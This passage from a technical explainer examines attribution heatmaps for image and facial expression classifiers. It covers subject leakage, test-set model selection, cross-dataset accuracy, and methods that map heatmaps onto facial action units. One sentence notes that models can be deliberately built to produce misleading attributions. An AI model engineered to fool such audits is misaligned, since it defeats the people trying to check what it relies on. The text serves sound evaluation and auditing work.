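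| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, participants were more sceptical of the model that relied on the background, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as that of the model without a known fault. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's heatmaps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture, so part of the difficulty was deciding what to conclude from this. Participants rated the model with wrong labels lowest, but mostly cited its predictions as the reason.

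In the later study with planted cues, SmoothGrad didn't help the 200 participants, even after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but, according to Adebayo and colleagues, were of limited use for predicting its answers to new images.

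### How much the heatmaps added

Some engineers object that attributions have rarely revealed anything new, despite all the research on them. An attribution can only highlight something in an input that the auditor already has. The auditor could instead look at the inputs that a model gets right and those it gets wrong, and check what the inputs in each group have in common.

The cases above partly support this objection. In the COVID-19 study, the test at other hospitals revealed the problem before the heatmaps did, and researchers already knew that text on X-rays could mislead a pneumonia detector. Earlier work had also found that classifiers trained with labels used the logos on garbage trucks. The copyright tag and the aeroplane padding are better examples of discoveries, but someone who sorted the horse pictures by the classifier's output might also have noticed the tag. A fair comparison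 would give one group of auditors heatmaps and another group only the images and predictions.

Published cases also can't show how often heatmaps work. Suppose 100 teams inspect the heatmaps of a flawed model and five find the flaw. If only those five publish, the literature contains five successes and no failures, although the method failed 95 per cent of the time. A team also has little reason to write a paper if it finds that erasing a suspicious bright spot changes nothing. The padding shortcut is unusual because the same paper reports both that people overlooked it and that SpRAy found it. Experiments with planted cues avoid the problem by counting misses and false alarms, and their results are much less encouraging than the case reports.

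For the same reason, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound. The evidence is even weaker if the developer has something to hide, because people can deliberately build models that produce misleading attributions.

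## How facial expression classifiers fail when trained on small or posed datasets

Testing a facial expression classifier on people and datasets excluded from its training can show whether it works on new faces, without the need for a heatmap. Such tests have revealed several common faults that anyone should know about before interpreting a facial classifier's heatmaps.

### The datasets

Much of the research on attributions for facial expressions uses three datasets. One of them, the extended Cohn-Kanade dataset (CK+), contains 593 short video sequences of 123 people, most of them posing. Each sequence starts with a neutral face and ends at the peak of an expression. According to *Computational efficient deep neural network with difference attention maps* (2020), coders recorded the action units in the last frame only, so there are 593 coded images. Only 327 sequences, from 118 people, also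 have an emotion label, according to *Landmark-Aware and Part-based Ensemble Transfer Learning Network for Facial Expression Recognition* (2021).

The Actor Study contains recordings of about 20 actors, and one study took 33,012 frames from them. The UNBC-McMaster archive contains 48,398 frames of spontaneous expressions from 25 patients with shoulder pain. The table also lists DISFA+, in which nine people mostly imitated facial movements and expressions from a demonstration.

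| Dataset | People | Frames | Frames per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 123 | 593 | About 5 |
| Actor Study | About 20 | 33,012 | About 1,650 |
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 | 48,398 | About 1,940 |
| DISFA+ | 9 | About 59,000 | About 6,600 |

### Thousands of frames from twenty people

Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, and even frames from different videos of one person share the same bone structure, skin and habits of expression. A classifier that has seen 1,650 frames of an actor therefore knows a lot about that actor and little about anyone else. Survey statisticians have a formula for samples of this kind. If there are n observations in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same group, they are worth about

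n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent observations for estimating an average. With 20 people, 1,650 frames each and ρ = 0.5, the 33,000 frames are worth about 40 independent ones. Doubling the frames per person leaves that number at 40, while doubling the people raises it to 80. With ρ = 0.1, the original frames would still be worth only about 200. Training a network is not the same as estimating an average, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

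Girard, Cohn and colleagues trained facial action unit detectors on spontaneous expressions from a set of 80 people, varying the number of people and the number of frames per person separately (*How much training data for facial action unit detection?*, 2015). Detectors that used the texture of the face performed better when trained on 64 people than on 8, whether each person contributed 450 frames or 3,600. Results were mixed for detectors that used only the positions of points on the face.

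Bishay, Ghoneim and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Which CNNs and Training Settings to Choose for Action Unit Detection?*, using about 55,000 webcam videos from more than 90 countries. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept all the people and used between 20 and 100 per cent of the frames, but it rose when they spread a fixed number of frames over more people.

In *Action Unit Recognition Transfer Across Datasets*, Wu, Butko and colleagues (2011) had training videos of only seven actors. They cut 5,264 frames to 627 by keeping one frame for each combination of facial movements in a video, and found no significant difference in performance.

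### The same person in training and test

Subject leakage means that the same people appear in both the training and test data. It is worst when the test set is a random 20 per cent of all the frames. For a test frame from the middle of a video, there is then a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the two neighbouring frames is in the training data. A program that finds the most similar training frame and copies its label would do very well without learning anything general about expressions.

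A subject-independent test avoids this by keeping all of each person's images on one side of the split. For CK+, researchers commonly sort the people into ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been tested on.

The 2011 FERA competition measured how much it helps to train a classifier on videos of the same people it is tested on. *Meta-Analysis of the First Facial Expression Recognition Challenge*, by Valstar, Mehu and colleagues, describes a simple baseline classifier that the organisers trained on seven actors. They tested it on new performances by three of these actors and by three others. The table shows the percentage of videos it classified correctly.

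| Emotion | Actors seen in training | New actors |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 92.3 | 85.7 |
| Joy | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Relief | 70.0 | 31.3 |
| Sadness | 90.0 | 26.7 |
| Fear | 40.0 | 6.7 |
| Average | 73.0 | 44.1 |

Guessing would give 20 per cent on average. The 29-point gap between familiar and new actors is a rough estimate, since one unusual actor among the three new ones could change it a lot. It also excludes the extra benefit of training on frames from the same video, because all the test videos were new. The best three competitors scored 94, 96 and 100 per cent on familiar actors, according to the University of Nottingham's *FERA2011 Challenge*, and someone who saw only those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

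The baseline for action units showed no such gap. Its F1, a score that balances missed movements against false alarms, averaged 0.42 for familiar actors and 0.45 for new ones. Perhaps movements are easier to recognize in new people than emotions are, since two actors may express relief differently but lower their brows in much the same way. However, the baseline was too weak to test this, because a detector that reported every movement in every frame would have scored 0.51 on the whole test set, compared with 0.45 for the baseline.

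Leakage can also make the classifier itself worse. With random splits, a developer tends to choose settings that favour memorising faces. Valstar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that keeping each person's data in a single split while choosing a detector's settings can improve its F1 by up to 9 per cent over random splits.

Data leakage also occurs outside facial expression research. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review that found it in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines. The warning signs it lists are unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between categories.

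### Choosing the model by its test score

Test data can influence training even if no person appears in both the training and test sets. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (Varanka, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in research on micro-expressions, involuntary facial movements that last at most half a second. Researchers in this field often train on everyone except one person, test on that person, and repeat for each person. Some programs checked the test score after every pass through the training data and kept the version of the network that scored highest.

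Choosing the best-scoring version of a network separately for each person inflates the result. In one competition dataset, 68 people contributed 442 clips, or about six each. A classifier that guesses at random among three emotions has a 10 per cent chance of getting at least four of six clips right. The best of 20 independent sets of guesses has an 88 per cent chance of doing so. Successive versions of a network are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the choice is repeated for all 68 people.

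Varanka and colleagues retrained three methods with and without this mistake. The scores are F1 averaged over the emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Best version chosen on test data | Fixed number of passes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMER | 77.2 | 49.6 | 27.6 |
| STSTNet | 77.4 | 71.2 | 6.2 |
| Off-ApexNet | 83.8 | 70.3 | 13.5 |

Of the three, only NMER had the leak in its original competition entry. When Varanka and colleagues chose its best version on separate validation data instead, it again scored 49.6. They found eight papers whose public code probably has the same problem, and 22 that compare their results with NMER's. Because the drop varied from 6 to 28 points, nobody can correct the published scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

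### Identity and recording conditions that predict the label

A classifier can use a person's identity as a shortcut if different people contribute different expressions. In CK+, the 118 people with emotion labels average fewer than three labelled sequences each. If frames from the same sequences are in both training and test data, a classifier that recognised only the person and guessed among that person's labels would be right at least 118 / 327 = 36 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing among all seven emotions. In Oulu-CASIA, another posed dataset, each of the 80 people shows all six emotions, so identity alone doesn't help.

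Recording conditions can also help a classifier identify which dataset a face came from. In *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias*, Li and Deng (2019) trained a simple classifier to do this for seven datasets. They aligned and cropped the faces first, used only 500 training images per dataset, and tested on different people. The classifier was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. CK+ and Oulu-CASIA were especially easy to recognise. Li and Deng attribute the differences between datasets to cameras, lighting, backgrounds, image processing and the kinds of people in each dataset.

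Visual differences between datasets become a shortcut when a developer combines datasets with different proportions of each emotion. *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (Suresh, Yeo and Ong, 2021) lists these proportions for twelve datasets. In its selection from EmotioNet, a collection of web images, 67 per cent of the training faces are happy and none are neutral. In KDEF, a posed dataset, each of the seven categories makes up 14 per cent. A classifier trained on both could raise its accuracy by answering "happy" whenever a picture looked like one from EmotioNet.

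That 79 per cent shows that the cue is available, but not that expression classifiers use it. When a classifier trains on a single dataset, every image has the same source, so the source can't predict the label. Only differences within the dataset can then serve as shortcuts, for example if the researchers recorded all the angry faces on one day under a different lamp.

### Posed expressions are stronger and more alike

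People who pose an expression tend to exaggerate it, especially if they are trained actors. The Facial Action Coding System grades each movement from 1 (a trace) to 5 (the maximum), with 0 for none. Suppose every happy face in the training data has a grade of 4 or 5 for AU12, the movement that raises the lip corners in a smile, and every neutral face has 0. Any threshold between 0 and 4 separates the two perfectly. If training settles on the midpoint, 2, the classifier will label a smile graded 1 as neutral, and the training data has no faint smiles that would reveal the mistake.

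*What's in a face* compared expressions posed by trained actors with those posed by untrained people. Measured automatically, action units were weaker in the untrained group for all six emotions. After setting aside the variation explained by other factors, the difference between the groups accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in strength for joy, but only 17 per cent for anger. The pattern of movements also differed, so making the untrained people's expressions uniformly stronger would not have made them match the actors'. Since both groups posed, these figures don't measure the gap between posed and spontaneous expressions.

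In a test cited by Suresh and colleagues, eight commercial classifiers identified between 48 and 62 per cent of facial expressions correctly, and did better on a dataset of posed expressions than on one of spontaneous expressions. Human observers identified 72.5 per cent correctly.

It is harder to show that posed training data cause the problem, because posed datasets are also usually small. Suresh and colleagues trained some networks on five laboratory datasets and others on five "in-the-wild" datasets of pictures from the web, films and online videos. The in-the-wild networks did better even on laboratory pictures, but they also had far more training images.

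Comparing datasets of similar size can partly separate the two explanations. The last column averages the results on four large in-the-wild datasets (RAF-DB, Aff-Wild2, FER-2013 and AffectNet).

| Training dataset | Type | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | Posed | 345 | 39.7% |
| SFEW | Film stills | 743 | 39.8% |
| KDEF | Posed | 784 | 33.6% |
| EmotioNet | Web images | 912 | 34.6% |
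| IASLab | Posed | 1,152 | 33.7% |

Among these small datasets, the posed ones are not clearly worse than the "in the wild" ones. The comparison is imperfect. EmotioNet has no neutral faces, so any network trained on it gets every neutral test image wrong, and "in the wild" faces aren't necessarily spontaneous, because film actors pose too. Still, the table suggests that much of posed datasets' disadvantage in such tests comes from their size.

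Wu and colleagues similarly found that an action unit detector trained only on the FERA actors did well on FERA but very poorly on a larger mixed collection. Their existing detector, trained on that larger collection, reached an F1 of 0.55 on FERA without training on it, compared with the organisers' baseline of 0.45. They concluded that the FERA data may be too small and idiosyncratic to train a detector for general use.

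### Rare movements and movements that occur together

Some action units are rare in the training data. Varanka and colleagues combined six micro-expression datasets with 2,031 clips in total. Coders had marked AU4 (lowered brows) in 708 clips but AU15 (lip corners pulled down) in only 52. A detector that never reported AU15 would be correct on 97.4 per cent of the clips but have an F1 of 0. When Varanka and colleagues trained on five of the datasets and tested on the sixth, one older method scored 0 on seven of the twelve action units, including AU6 and AU12.

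Rarity explains only part of the low scores. AU14, the dimpler, occurred in 277 clips, but the methods averaged an F1 of only about 25 out of 100 on it. They averaged closer to 30 on AU17, the chin raiser, which occurred in only 86 clips. Varanka and colleagues point out that AU12, AU14 and AU15 look very similar when they are weak.

OpenFace, a program psychologists use to estimate action units from video, also measures some movements more reliably than others. *Quantifying dynamic facial expressions under naturalistic conditions* reports that OpenFace agrees well with human coders on AU12 (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on AU15 (0.39). A conclusion about sadness that depends on AU15 is therefore less secure than one about smiles that depends on AU12.

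A detector can also learn to use the wrong movement when two movements always occur together in the training data. If AU6 and AU12 appear together in every training smile, a detector for AU6 can use the mouth instead of the cheeks without losing accuracy, much like the two classifiers of happiness in the discussion of correlated features.

Valstar and colleagues note that posed datasets such as Cohn-Kanade contain only a limited number of combinations of facial movements, while spontaneous expressions contain many more. A detector trained on posed faces can therefore learn to infer one movement from another that usually accompanies it. The paper's own baseline partly avoided this problem by giving the upper-face detectors only the top half of the picture, so its detector for AU6 (raised cheeks) could not use the mouth. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show how often other detectors take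 this shortcut. Measuring that would require scoring them separately on faces that break the usual combinations, such as a polite smile without raised cheeks or a squint without a smile.

### Datasets that label the same face differently

A classifier can also lose accuracy on a new dataset because the people who labelled it followed different rules from those used for the training data. Varanka and colleagues describe 20 clips in one dataset that contain only action unit 14. Two are labelled "repression", three "happiness" and 15 "others". A classifier given only the action units would have to give all 20 clips the same label, so it could get at most 15 right.

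To measure this limit more generally, they trained a classifier to predict the emotion label from the coded action units and tested it on the same clips, which makes the task as easy as possible. The F1 was 96 on the SAMM dataset but only 32 on CASME3, where the labels came from what people said they felt. When the CASME3 labels followed directly from the action units, the score was 100. The first two scores are hard to compare exactly because the datasets have different emotions, but a model trained on one kind of label will seem to fail on the other.

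The emotion labels in CK+ are based partly on action units. A CK+ classifier that relies on AU12 for "happy" may therefore have learned the labelling rule, so its success is not evidence that happy people generally move their faces this way.

Action unit labels are more consistent but still imperfect. Five of the six micro-expression datasets report agreement between coders, ranging from 0.71 to 0.85, where 1 is complete agreement. Researchers also use different thresholds for counting a movement as present. *Computational efficient deep neural network with difference attention maps* counts a movement in DISFA+ as present only if it reaches the second level of strength. A detector trained this way would ignore faint movements and be scored as missing them on a dataset that counts even the faintest ones.

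### How far accuracy falls on other datasets

Cross-dataset tests measure the combined effect of these differences. Li and Deng trained classifiers of seven expressions on one dataset at a time. Average accuracy was 63.8 per cent on new people from the same dataset and 39.4 per cent on the other datasets. No one appeared in both the training and test data, so subject leakage can't explain the drop. For CK+, accuracy fell from 85.4 to 41.9 per cent.

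When the task was only to say whether a face is happy, the CK+ classifier's accuracy fell much less, from 94.2 to 86.0 per cent. This smaller drop isn't very reassuring, because most faces in these datasets aren't happy. In FER-2013, for example, only about a quarter are, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

Suresh and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with twelve datasets. Average accuracy was 76.4 per cent when they trained and tested on the same dataset and 42.0 per cent when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. Training on eleven datasets and testing on the twelfth raised cross-dataset accuracy to 65.6 per cent. They don't say whether the same people appeared in both the training and test sets when they split the laboratory datasets. If so, the within-dataset accuracy is too high and the drop is exaggerated.

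The averages hide large differences between datasets. The last column shows accuracy after training on the other eleven.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| KDEF | 89.8% | 83.9% |
| JAFFE | 90.9% | 51.8% |
| GEMEP | 83.1% | 34.6% |
| AffectNet | 55.8% | 48.6% |

Results on a single test dataset can therefore be misleading. Testing only on CK+ would suggest that these networks work nearly as well on unfamiliar data as on familiar data, while testing only on GEMEP, the collection of acted performances from which FERA took its videos, would suggest that they hardly work at all. Results on CK+ have also improved greatly over time. *Going Deeper in Facial Expression Recognition using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported 93.2 per cent accuracy on new people from CK+, but only 64.2 per cent after training on other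 datasets.

More training data generally helped. Across their experiments, Suresh and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training images was associated with a gain of about 10 percentage points on an unfamiliar dataset.

By 2026, researchers were using much larger models, including ones that combine images with language. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reviews 167 studies, 93 of them from 2023 or later, and describes consistent gains from newer designs. It still lists subjective labels, too few examples of most emotions, and differences between people and cultures among the main difficulties. The accuracy figures above come from older, smaller networks, so they probably understate how well the best current systems can do on a new face. The figures are more relevant to a network that someone trains today on CK+ or 20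 actors to study its heatmaps.

### A shortcut or too little data

A classifier can use the right part of the face and still do poorly on new people because it has seen too few people to learn how that part varies. For example, it may mistake naturally low brows for a frown. Wu and colleagues found that certain action unit detectors responded more to some people's neutral faces than to others'. Low accuracy on new people therefore doesn't show that a classifier relies on a shortcut.

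The FERA results probably reflect this second problem. Each actor in the training set performed every emotion three to five times, so an actor's identity was little help in predicting the label. A better explanation for the drop from 73 to 44 per cent is that the classifier learned how seven particular actors express relief or sadness.

Separating the two explanations requires varying the suspected cue independently of the expression. Suppose that in the training data a lamp is on for every angry face and off for every neutral one. Two classifiers trained on this data are tested on new people, half of them angry, with the lamp on for half of each group. Each gets 60 per cent right. One uses the lamp for 80 per cent of the faces and classifies the rest correctly from the brows. The other uses only the brows, and mistakes angry faces for neutral as often as neutral faces for angry.

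| | Accuracy on new people | "Angry" answers with the lamp on | "Angry" answers with the lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the lamp | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Misreads the brows | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The two classifiers have identical accuracy, but only the first responds to the lamp. Swapping the side markers on chest X-rays worked on the same principle.

Adding training data is a less reliable way to tell the two classifiers apart. More people recorded under the same lamp would help the second classifier but leave the first one's shortcut intact. More datasets would probably help both, because they add new faces and also break the link between the lamp and anger. The rise from 42.0 to 65.6 per cent with eleven training datasets is therefore compatible with either explanation.

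Varanka and colleagues offer clearer evidence that a lack of data can be a serious problem in itself. They tested on one micro-expression dataset and increased the number of other datasets used for training from one to five. The F1 of ResNet-18, a general-purpose network, rose from 10.4 to 43.1, while that of a small network designed for micro-expressions rose from 31.5 to 43.4. ResNet-18 did so badly with one training dataset that there is little need to suppose it relied on a shortcut.

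A classifier that misreads brows needs training data from more people, whereas one that relies on the lamp needs data in which the lamp doesn't predict the label, or training that ties its predictions to action units.

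## Translating heatmaps into facial action units

A psychologist who trains a classifier of happiness usually wants a conclusion such as "the network called this face happy because the lip corners went up". A heatmap only offers bright pixels around the mouth. To get from those pixels to AU12, the movement that pulls up the lip corners, the psychologist has to assume four things:

1. The scores are faithful, so the classifier does rely on the bright pixels.
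2. The bright region belongs to AU12 and not to some other action unit.
3. The classifier responds to the movement of the lip corners, and not to how this mouth looks at rest.
4. AU12 is present in this face.

The conclusion depends on all four assumptions. If each held for 80 per cent of images, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

### How each assumption can fail

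Some LRP rules produce nearly the same map for different categories, which is one of many reasons given earlier to doubt that scores are faithful. This matters especially for faces, because a face often shows several action units at once. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues found this problem with a photograph of a cat and a dog when they used a single rule throughout the network (*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, 2019). Using different rules in different layers produced maps that distinguished the two animals.

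Even a perfectly faithful map may not identify the action unit. AU12 raises the lip corner and AU15 lowers it, so a bright lip corner fits a smile and a sad mouth equally well. The sign of the score doesn't help, because it indicates only whether the pixels count for or against the category.

*XFERa* (Macchiarulo, De Carolis and colleagues, 2025) assigns each action unit to some of 68 landmarks, points that a program marks on the jaw, brows, eyes, nose and mouth. These assignments show how much the regions overlap.

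| Action unit | Movement | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| AU1 | Inner brows up | All 10 brow points |
| AU2 | Outer brows up | All 10 brow points |
| AU4 | Brows down | All 10 brow points and 2 on the nose |
| AU12 | Lip corners up | All 20 mouth points |
| AU15 | Lip corners down | 8 of the 20 mouth points |
| AU23 | Lips tightened | All 20 mouth points |
| AU26 | Jaw dropped | 17 of the 20 mouth points |

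A finer map could separate the inner brow from the outer brow, but no map of locations can separate up from down.

The third assumption is hard to check with a single photograph because it shows the movement and the resting face together. If the mouth is bright in the heatmap, the classifier could be responding to lipstick or a moustache. The crease between nose and mouth appears on a young face mainly during a smile, but on many older faces it is permanent. One remedy is to use Integrated Gradients, which unlike LRP compares the photograph with a baseline, and to choose a neutral photograph of the same person as that baseline. The two photographs have to line up exactly, or the attributions will also reflect a slight turn of the head.

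A bright region doesn't show that any action unit is present. A classifier can label a face "neutral" because the lip corners are not raised, and a faithful map would highlight a mouth that isn't moving. To find out which action units are present, someone has to code the face or run a detector, and detectors make mistakes. Rieger and colleagues quote F1 scores for OpenFace on the Actor Study that range from 0.19 for AU10, the raising of the upper lip, to 0.47 for AU6. If a detector with an F1 of 0.19 had as many misses as false alarms, 81 per cent of its AU10 detections would be wrong. These expressions were posed, and posed expressions tend to be stronger than spontaneous ones and should be easier to detect.

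### Adding up the attribution inside a region

Researchers have tried three main routes from a classifier to action units. The most direct is to draw a region for each unit and calculate the relevance share μ, which the experiment with the grid of disconnected photographs also used. Kohlbrenner and colleagues define it together with a version that corrects for the size of the region:

μ = R_in / R_tot

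μ_w = μ × S_tot / S_in

R_in is the positive attribution inside the region, and R_tot is the positive attribution in the whole image. S_in and S_tot are the pixel counts of the region and the image. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, μ equals the region's share of the image area and μ_w equals 1.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used μ to compare versions of LRP on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They first checked what the networks relied on by replacing either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. The output fell more when the object was replaced, which suggested that the networks mostly relied on the objects and that a map with a higher μ was probably more faithful.

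Rieger and colleagues instead assume the LRP map is accurate and use μ to judge the network, a detector of action units related to pain. *Domain-Specific Evaluation of Visual Explanations for Application-Grounded Facial Expression Recognition* (Finzel, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) does the same with two networks. In both studies, μ was mostly low. But a low μ for AU4 could mean that the network ignores the brows or that LRP assigns relevance to the wrong region, and μ can't distinguish the two. Covering the brows and rerunning the detector would help show which is true.

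Both studies calculate μ only for images in which the unit is present and the detector reports it. This addresses the fourth assumption but excludes false alarms, where a shortcut might be easiest to see.

Rieger and colleagues draw the regions as rectangles. Finzel and colleagues object that the rectangle for AU9 (nose wrinkling) also contains background, so a network that used the background could still get a high μ. They instead use polygons that follow the landmarks more closely.

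A smaller region will usually have a lower μ, whatever the network does. For example, a box around the brows might cover 40 per cent of the image and have a μ of 0.50, while a polygon inside it covers 5 per cent and has a μ of 0.12.

| Part of the image | Share of the area | Share of the attribution (μ) | Relative to an even spread (μ_w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 5% | 0.12 | 2.4 |
| Rest of the box | 35% | 0.38 | 1.09 |
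| Whole box | 40% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Outside the box | 60% | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The attribution is clearly concentrated on the brows, which receive 2.4 times what an even spread would give them, compared with 1.25 times for the whole box. Yet with a pass mark of 0.5, the box would pass and the polygon would fail. Finzel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct μ for region size, and recommend doing so.

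The corrected value is hard to compare across regions because its maximum is 1 divided by the region's share of the area. That maximum is 2.5 for the box and 20 for the polygon, so 2.4 would be nearly perfect for the box but modest for the polygon. An even spread over the whole image is also an easy standard to beat. If the face fills 60 per cent of the image and the attribution is spread evenly over the face alone, the polygon gets 0.05 / 0.60 = 0.083 of it. A share of 0.12 is then only 1.44 times what one would expect from a network with no preference for the brows.

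Low scores outside the polygon can also lower its μ. If a polygon covers 5% of the pixels, and each pixel scores 10 inside it and 1 outside, the polygon stands out in the heatmap, but its μ is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95) = 0.34. Finzel and colleagues mention a long tail of low scores as a possible reason for their results, and suggest ignoring scores below a threshold. The result then depends on the threshold.

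Because μ leaves out negative attribution, it can make evidence against a category look like support. Suppose in a map for "sad", the brows score +3, the mouth scores +3 in some pixels and −5 in others, and everything else scores 0. The mouth has a μ of 0.5, the same as the brows, although on balance it counts against "sad".

### From heatmaps to named objects

The same arithmetic can link a heatmap to objects instead of movements. Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens (2024), in *EmoCAM*, study EmoNet, a network that predicts which emotion a picture evokes in the viewer. They run it on 25,869 pictures of people in everyday scenes and process each picture as follows:

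1. An object detector draws boxes around objects of up to 601 kinds, including faces, mouths, food and furniture.
2. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for EmoNet's answer.
3. The program averages the heatmap inside each box and keeps the boxes with an average above 0.3.

For each emotion, it then calculates the percentage of pictures in which each kind of object passed. Faces and clothing had the highest percentages. Sports equipment was linked to "excitement" and food to "craving", which seems reasonable, but the link between plants and "surprise" looks more like an artifact of the data.

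Averaging attribution inside the box corrects for area, as μ_w does, but it favours small boxes. In one picture, the ear ranked first because its small box happened to lie on a bright spot. If an ear of 100 pixels averages 0.8 and a face of 10,000 pixels averages 0.5, the ear ranks higher, although the face has over 60 times as much attribution in total. The total favours large regions, so it is safer to report both the average and the total.

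The percentages also depend on how common an object is. Suppose 95 of 100 pictures contain a face and 57 of those faces pass, while five contain a ball and all five balls pass. The table would give faces 57 per cent and balls 5 per cent, even though the ball is bright every time it appears. Since all the pictures show people, this probably exaggerates the importance of faces. It may also explain some of the close agreement Doulfoukar and colleagues found between five attribution methods, because all five tables depend on the same detected objects.

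Doulfoukar and colleagues followed up the link between sports equipment and excitement by pasting a rugby ball into a picture.

| Position of the ball | "Joy" | "Excitement" |
|---|---|---|
| No ball | 92.9% | 1.8% |
| Over one person's head | 30.2% | 66.1% |
| Just to the right of that person's face | 43.9% | 42.1% |
| Over the other person's head | 52.0% | 30.7% |

The rugby ball raised "excitement" even when it was next to the face, so the effect doesn't come only from hiding the face. When the researchers pasted objects at 17 positions in every picture, "excitement" was the most common new label at four positions for the rugby ball, seven for a soccer ball and none for a lotus flower. This is much better evidence than the heatmaps that the classifier relies on sports equipment.

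EmoCAM's object detector can recognize a mouth but not a raised lip corner, so the method can name a facial region but can't identify the movement within it.

### Running a detector next to the classifier

A second route leaves the recognition of movements to a separate program. XFERa, the system by Macchiarulo and colleagues, combines an emotion classifier with OpenFace. The classifier was right on 87 per cent of web images similar to its training data, but on only 66 per cent of 490 posed faces from KDEF. To explain an answer, XFERa goes through these steps:

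1. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for the predicted emotion.
2. A landmark counts as "hot" if the heatmap there exceeds the average over the face by at least one standard deviation.
3. An action unit passes if at least 70 per cent of its landmarks are hot.
4. It stays in the explanation only if OpenFace gives it a score of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The detector adds some information because it can distinguish raised lip corners from lowered ones. But the result shows only that a movement occurred in a bright region of the heatmap. The classifier could still be responding to the lipstick or the teeth.

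XFERa also considers only the action units that its designers associate with the predicted emotion. For "happy", these are AU6 and AU12. If the classifier labelled a face "happy" because of the brows, XFERa could not include them in its explanation. AU15 can appear only for "sad" and "disgust", so whether an explanation describes the lip corners as up or down depends on the predicted label as well as on OpenFace. The heatmap has little effect on this choice, because all of AU15's landmarks are also landmarks of AU12. The explanations will therefore tend to agree with psychology textbooks and seem plausible, even when they aren't faithful to the classifier.

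### Explaining a second model

Some researchers avoid pixels by training a separate model to predict emotion from action units or similar measurements. In *Comparing Approaches for Explaining DNN-Based Facial Expression Classifications*, ter Burg and Kaya (2022) describe a model that uses 40 measurements, such as the width of the mouth and the slope of the eyebrows, and explain its predictions with SHAP. The advantage is that a high score for mouth width doesn't need to be translated into a facial region. However, the score applies only to the model that uses these measurements, not to an image classifier trained for the same task.

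*A Hybrid Explainable AI Framework Applied to Global and Local Facial Expression Recognition* (Deramgozin, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2021) uses both kinds of model together. A convolutional network classifies photographs from CK+, and LIME highlights the patches that matter to its prediction. Separately, a program estimates the strength of 13 action units, and a small network predicts the emotion from those estimates. The paper presents the second prediction as a way to reinforce or undermine the first.

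The convolutional network classified 97.03 per cent of the images correctly and the small network 88 per cent. If both figures refer to the same test images, the networks must have given different answers for at least 9 per cent of them. An explanation of the small network can't account for the convolutional network's answers on those images.

The two networks may rely on different features even when they agree. In the discussion of correlated features, classifiers A and B gave identical outputs on every training face, although one relied mostly on the lip corners and the other mostly on the cheeks. Agreement makes it more likely that the answer is right, especially if the models tend to make different mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence of how the first model reached that answer.

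### Looking for action units inside the network

A third approach is to look for filters inside an emotion classifier that respond to particular facial movements. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Facial Action Units When Doing Expression Recognition?*, Khorrami, Paine and Huang (2015) trained a network on eight expressions from CK+, including neutral faces, without using action unit labels. It correctly classified 95.1 per cent of the images of people who were not in the training data.

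They picked ten of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer and found the ten training images that activated each one most strongly. They then used guided backpropagation to show which part of the face activated the filter. Many of the resulting pictures resembled an action unit, such as the stretched mouth of a surprised face. Adebayo and colleagues later found that maps from this technique can stay the same when the weights are random, so the pictures are weak evidence on their own.

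Khorrami and colleagues therefore also compared each filter with the action units that human coders had recorded. For one filter and one action unit, let Q be the distribution of the filter's strongest response in images with the unit, and R its distribution in images without it. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ Q(a) × log [ Q(a) / R(a) ]

where the sum runs over the levels of response a. Suppose there are only two levels, strong and weak. If a filter responds strongly to 80 per cent of the faces with AU12 and 10 per cent of those without it, D = 0.8 × ln 8 + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.36. If the figures for AU6 are 60 and 20 per cent, D = 0.38. The filter then counts as a match for AU12. By this measure, three of the ten filters matched AU12, and most of the matches agreed with the pictures.

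Breuer and Kimmel (2017), in *Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions*, used a simpler rule on a similar network. They matched a filter to an action unit if the unit was present in all of the few images that activated the filter most. Of 50 active filters, 43 matched at least one unit, which they call an amazingly high correlation.

This result is less remarkable given how the images overlap. Surprised faces usually share raised brows, wide eyes and an open mouth, so a filter that responded to surprise in general would match several action units without being specific to any of them. Khorrami and colleagues also used three nearly identical frames from the end of each video, so the ten images that activated a filter most strongly could come from as few as four videos.

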